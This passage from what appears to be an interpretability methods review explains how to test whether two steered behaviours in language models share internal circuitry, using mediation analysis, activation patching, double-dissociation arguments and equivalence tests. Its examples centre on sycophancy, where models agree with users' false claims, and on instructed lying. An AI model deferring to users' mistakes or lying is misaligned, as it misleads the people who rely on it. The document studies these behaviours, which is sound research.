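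Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, tested for this kind of coupling in 12 open models. Pandey measured how much each attention head's output changed between wrong and correct user opinions, and separately between false and true statements with different content. In Gemma 2 2B, 13 of the 15 heads that changed most were the same in both tasks, compared with about one expected by chance.

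### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it changes the behaviour. When Pandey zeroed the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B, agreement with users' false claims rose from 28% to 81%, so the heads are necessary for resisting a mistaken user. But the model's accuracy at judging isolated statements hardly changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference rather than knowledge. The test therefore fails to show coupling, because the heads were necessary for only one of the two tasks. The same test in Qwen3 8B is uninformative. Accuracy stayed at 50%, about what guessing would give on an even mix of true and false statements, so it had no room to fall.

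A component can also fail the test because the model has backups that do the same job. In a 70-billion-parameter model, replacing the shared heads' outputs with their averages no longer had the expected effect, which Pandey attributes to redundancy. Jain and colleagues found three attention heads for sycophancy in Gemma 2 9B that could substitute for one another. Researchers should therefore remove suspected backups together as well as one at a time.

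A component is sufficient if activating it alone produces the behaviour. In Phi-4, restoring the signals from the shared heads recovered 90% to 102% of the difference between contrasting prompts in three tasks: sycophancy, judging statements and lying on instruction. Other heads recovered almost nothing. Sufficiency is weaker evidence than necessity about what the model normally does, because a strong enough signal can produce a behaviour by an unusual route. A component can also be necessary without being sufficient. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) found that ablating one empathy direction in a Gemma model lowered a classifier's empathy score, but adding the direction did not measurably change the score.

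An intervention is specific if it leaves unrelated behaviours unchanged. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) tested this in a model that had to work out a hidden variable and report it. Replacing the residual stream at layer 39 with its average over other examples cut accuracy at reporting the variable from 98% to 38%, while accuracy on a control task with the same format rose by 8 percentage points. Zeroing the MLP at the same layer lowered control accuracy by 22 points, which shows that the control task could be disrupted. A stable control score is much more convincing when a check like this shows that the score can change.

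All three tests need matched comparisons. In the same study, removing a random direction had almost no effect, even when the researchers scaled it to remove exactly as much activation as the correct concept's direction. As a stricter control, they also removed directions for 20 rival concepts, and the most damaging of these removals did much less damage than removing the correct concept's direction.

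Another strict control is a direction built by the same procedure from shuffled labels. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) found that removing the direction for a cue from Llama 3.2 3B had a clearly larger effect than removing a random direction with matched geometry, but removing a shuffled-label direction reproduced most of the effect. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) ablates whole attention heads and MLPs, and controls for the severity of the damage by measuring how far each ablation shifts the model's next-token predictions.

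### How much of the side effect passes through the component?

Suppose steering along A changes B, and we think the effect passes through a component M. Causal mediation analysis tests this by steering along A while holding M at the value it has without steering. Write Y(s, m) for the rate of behaviour B, where s is 1 if steering is on and 0 if it is off, and m is 1 if M has its steered value and 0 if it has its unsteered value. Then

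total side effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)

effect through M = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)

and the share that passes through M is the second divided by the first.

Suppose steering towards warmth raises agreement with false claims from 30% to 50%, a side effect of 20 points. With M held at its unsteered value, steering raises agreement only to 34%, so the side effect falls to 4 points. The other 16 points, or 80%, pass through M. The steered and unsteered runs must process the same text, because otherwise the unsteered run has no matching value of M to use.

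This calculation credits M with effects that it produces only in combination with the rest of the network, as Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. To separate these out, we can turn steering off and give M its steered value. Suppose agreement is then 36%. M alone adds 6 points, the rest of the network alone adds 4, and the interaction is

Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) − Y(1, 0) + Y(0, 0) = 50 − 36 − 34 + 30 = 10

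So M accounts for 80% of the side effect if we include the interaction and 30% if we don't. It is better to report all four rates than either percentage. The term "natural indirect effect" is also ambiguous, because some researchers use it for the 16 points and others for the 6.

The choice of measure can matter a great deal. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by both measures. The two rankings were almost identical for subject–verb agreement, where the contrasting prompts differed by one word, but their correlation was only 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium for a task that requires choosing which of two people receives something.

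Smaller interventions reduce the problem. If the later layers respond smoothly, the interaction is roughly proportional to the change in M times the change in everything that bypasses it, so halving the steering strength cuts the interaction to about a quarter but the separate effects only to about half. A share that stays similar across several low strengths is more trustworthy than one measured at a single high strength.

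Backups also make the percentages misleading. If either of two components can transmit the whole side effect, the effect disappears only when both are held fixed, so each has a share of 0% but together they have a share of 100%. Shares can also exceed 100%. In GPT-2 Small, ablating the 26 attention heads in a well-studied circuit lowered the model's score by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. By that measure, the circuit accounts for 129% of the attention heads' effect.

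A high share can also be trivial, because holding the whole final residual stream at its unsteered value removes every side effect, whichever behaviours are involved. The share for M is therefore informative only when compared with the shares for other components of similar size at a similar depth.

Even a well-measured 80% shows only that M lies on a path from the steered direction to B. To test whether A also depends on M, a researcher has to check whether holding M fixed weakens steering's intended effect on A. If A rises by 30 points whether or not M is held fixed, M lies on a branch that leads only to B. Researchers can run the same test in reverse by steering along B and measuring A.

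A ratio of two small effects is imprecise. If the 20-point and 4-point effects each have an independent standard error of 3 points, the 95% interval for the 80% share runs from about 50% to 110%.

A related removal test overturned an apparent link in Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They steered four models and measured self-reported risk-seeking in questionnaires and risk-taking in two gambling games. Steering vectors built from instructions about a game changed both, which suggested a common disposition. But when the researchers removed components for surface cues, such as choosing larger quantities, the vectors kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour. Some of what they removed may have been part of the intended behaviour, since taking more risk in these games means turning over more cards or pumping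 a balloon more times.

### Swapping activations between behaviours

Mediation can show that two behaviours depend on the same component, but the component might carry different information for each. An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, tests this by copying the component's activations from one prompt into the model's run on another. To swap only a subspace, we compute

x′ = x + P(x_source − x)

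where P projects onto the subspace. If x is (3, 4), x_source is (1, 7) and the subspace is the first axis, x′ is (1, 4).

Suppose we think that a model uses the same signal for falsehood to check facts and to resist mistaken users. We record the signal while the model judges the false statement that Sydney is the capital of Australia. We then copy it into a conversation in which a user correctly says that Paris is the capital of France. If both behaviours use the same signal, the model should become more likely to disagree with the user. Copying the signal from a true statement into the same conversation should change little. If it also makes the model disagree more, the copying itself may be disrupting the model. Such disruption could explain why the memory transplants described earlier changed a model's answers without transferring the intended one.

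The copied values come from the model's own processing. This is an advantage over zeroing a component or adding noise, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) warns can push activations outside their natural range. A swap can still create a combination of values that never occurs naturally, especially if the two prompts are very different.

Pandey's results show why it helps to also swap activations between tasks. Pandey copied activations between contrasting prompts within each task and compared the effects of individual connections. Across 275 connections in Gemma 2 2B, the effects for sycophancy and for judging statements had a correlation of 0.993. This is strong evidence that the same connections matter in both tasks, but not that an activation from one task would work in the other. When users gave opinions on questions with no factual answer,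 many of the same heads were involved, but they wrote along a direction almost orthogonal to the one for factual errors. Swapping activations between the opinion and factual-error tasks should therefore fail.

Researchers should also look at the results for individual prompts, because comparing averages can hide errors that cancel out (*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, 2023).

### Double dissociation and its critics

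Neuropsychologists face the opposite problem of showing that two abilities depend on separate systems. Their best-known argument is double dissociation, in which one patient has lost the first ability but kept the second, and another patient shows the reverse. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) gives a famous example from memory research. After brain surgery, patient HM could still repeat short lists of digits but could not form new long-term memories. Patient KF could form long-term memories but, given two digits, could recall only the first. The leading theory at the time was that information reached long-term memory through short-term memory, and KF's case was strong evidence against it.

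A single dissociation is weaker evidence, because damage to one system may affect only the harder of two tasks. Even two opposite dissociations can come from one system. Suppose a patient with mild damage scores 95% on task I and 70% on task II, while a patient with severe damage scores 10% and 20%. The first patient does better on task I and the second on task II, but the first outperforms the second on both. Davies, following the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, explains that the results must cross over, so that each patient outperforms the other on one task. If performance on both tasks can only fall as damage increases, damage to a single resource can't produce a crossover.

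Requiring a crossover helps interpret the sycophancy results. On questions the model could answer, it showed more sycophantic and more genuine agreement when steered towards sycophantic agreement than when steered against genuine agreement, so there was no crossover. There was a crossover on TruthfulQA, where each vector raised its target kind of agreement more than the other vector did.

A crossover doesn't show that the systems are wholly separate. Davies describes two tasks that both use the same two components, but task I relies more on one and task II more on the other. Partial damage to each component can then produce a double dissociation. The account of sycophancy that uses one agreement direction and one truth direction has this structure.

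Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, supposes that two tasks share everything except one tiny component each. Damage to those components can produce an arbitrarily extreme double dissociation. In Chater's analogy, one person is allergic to prawns and another to peanuts, but the same digestive system handles both foods.

Other critics produced double dissociations by damaging artificial networks. Plaut (1995) trained a network to map written words to their meanings, then removed connections at random. Damage to the same pathway sometimes impaired abstract words more and sometimes concrete words more. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, repeated the experiment in a simpler network, using 100 damaged copies as simulated patients. Random damage to the connections from spelling to meaning again produced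 both patterns. But damage to the connections within the meaning layer almost always impaired concrete words more, so the network had become partly specialised.

Juola and Plunkett argue in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* that double dissociations are the two tails of a bell curve. Even if damage affects two abilities about equally on average, some patients will by chance lose more of the first and others more of the second. Reporting only the extreme cases will therefore produce a double dissociation.

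The objection about chance is easier to answer in language models than in patients. A researcher can apply the same ablation to thousands of prompts, and can choose the components on one set of prompts and test them on another. Chater's objection still applies in full, as a large experiment in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) illustrates. The researchers identified the 0.1% of MLP neurons that mattered most for each of 46 tasks, which covered language and formal, physical and social reasoning. Disabling one task's neurons reduced accuracy by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain, but only 2.5% on tasks in other domains.

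This is a large-scale double dissociation, and it held in all six models. But Han and colleagues selected neurons by comparing two versions of each problem with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. A neuron that contributes equally to both versions gets a low score, even if every task needs it. The experiment therefore shows that the four domains have separate specialised neurons, but not how much other processing they share.

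Attention heads don't always satisfy another of neuropsychologists' assumptions, that the undamaged parts of a system keep working as before. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found a head in GPT-2 Small that normally hurt performance but helped after they ablated a group of other heads. Such compensation can protect one behaviour but not another, which would look like a dissociation even if both behaviours normally used the ablated heads.

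Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, proposed a different test, called reversed association. It requires one comparison in which both behaviours change in the same direction and another in which they change in opposite directions. If a single internal quantity drives both behaviours, and each behaviour only rises or only falls as that quantity increases, they must always change in the same direction or always in opposite directions. The TruthfulQA results have the required pattern, if the smaller changes are real. Steering towards genuine agreement raised both behaviours, but switching from the genuine agreement vector to the sycophancy vector raised one and lowered the other.

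A reversed association would rule out a single driver of both behaviours, but they could still share mechanisms. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, show that it can also occur when both behaviours use the same two processes, even if one of those processes depends on the other. The test also fails if a behaviour rises and then falls as steering strength increases, which often happens, so it must be run over a range of strengths where each behaviour changes in only one direction.

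### Supporting a claim of separation

An equivalence test can support the claim that two behaviours are separate, but the absence of a significant side effect does not establish it. The test passes only if the whole confidence interval for the side effect lies within a margin that the researcher set in advance. The usual version uses a 90% interval, which corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. With a margin of ±5 percentage points, a side effect of 1 point with a standard error of 2 passes, because the interval runs from −2.3 to 4.3. With the same estimate and a standard error of 4, the interval runs from −5.6 to 7.6 and the test fails.

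A small sample may not be enough to rule out effects that matter. Some ablations in *Detection != Reliable Control* used 15 examples and could detect only effects of about one point or more on the rating scale, so the paper claims only that there was no large effect.

Interpretability researchers rarely state how small a change must be to count as negligible. Pandey set such a margin in advance when training two models to be less sycophantic. The training reduced sycophancy by 93% in Mistral 7B and 46% in Gemma 2 2B. Pandey measured how well a probe for one task worked on the other by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The change in AUROC stayed within the margin of 0.05, which supports the claim that training changed the behaviour without removing the shared signal. A claim that two behaviours are separate needs the same kind of test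 on the behaviours themselves.

Both behaviours also need to be able to increase and decrease on the prompts used, and Ong and colleagues chose their prompts with this in mind. Showing that another intervention changes the behaviour on the same prompts is even better.

Kocielnik and colleagues measured effects in multiples of the standard deviation for random directions. Vectors built from descriptions of risk-taking people changed self-reports by a median of 6.6 but behaviour by only 0.7, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 1.1. Vectors built from the model's own choices in the games changed behaviour by 42.1 and self-reports by 1.8. Behaviour could therefore have changed more than it did with the first kind of vector, and each kind had its larger effect on a different measure. At strengths from half to eight times the usual level, neither kind reliably changed both.

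This is good evidence that what the models said about risk and what they did in the games have largely separate causes. It is weaker evidence about risk-taking in general, because vectors built from choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other and may represent how to play a particular game.

Testing several layers matters because the same kind of vector can work differently at different depths. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Sinii and colleagues found that a reasoning vector at the second-to-last layer worked mostly through the next MLP, while one at the last layer directly made certain words more likely. Vectors for two behaviours might therefore both work through that MLP but promote different words at the last layer.

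### What each pattern of evidence permits

The table assumes that a researcher has ruled out the other possible causes of side effects, and that "neither" means the effects passed an equivalence test. A circuit counts as "shared" if intervening on the common part changes how both behaviours respond to steering, not merely if the behaviours have components in common.

| Directions | Side effects | Circuit | Conclusion |
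|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | In both directions | Shared | Coupled, if the shared part is necessary for both behaviours |
| Similar | In both directions | Separate | Each direction may include part of the other; rebuild them from factorial data |
| Similar | Neither | Shared or separate | No coupling at the tested strengths; later layers may ignore the overlap |
| Orthogonal | In both directions | Shared | Coupled through a later component, if it is necessary for both |
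| Orthogonal | In both directions | Separate | The link lies outside the tested circuits |
| Similar or orthogonal | A changes B only | Shared in part | One-way coupling, most simply a chain from A to B |
| Orthogonal | Neither | Shared | Common components that carry different signals, without coupling |
| Orthogonal | Neither | Separate | Separate at the tested layers and strengths, on similar prompts |
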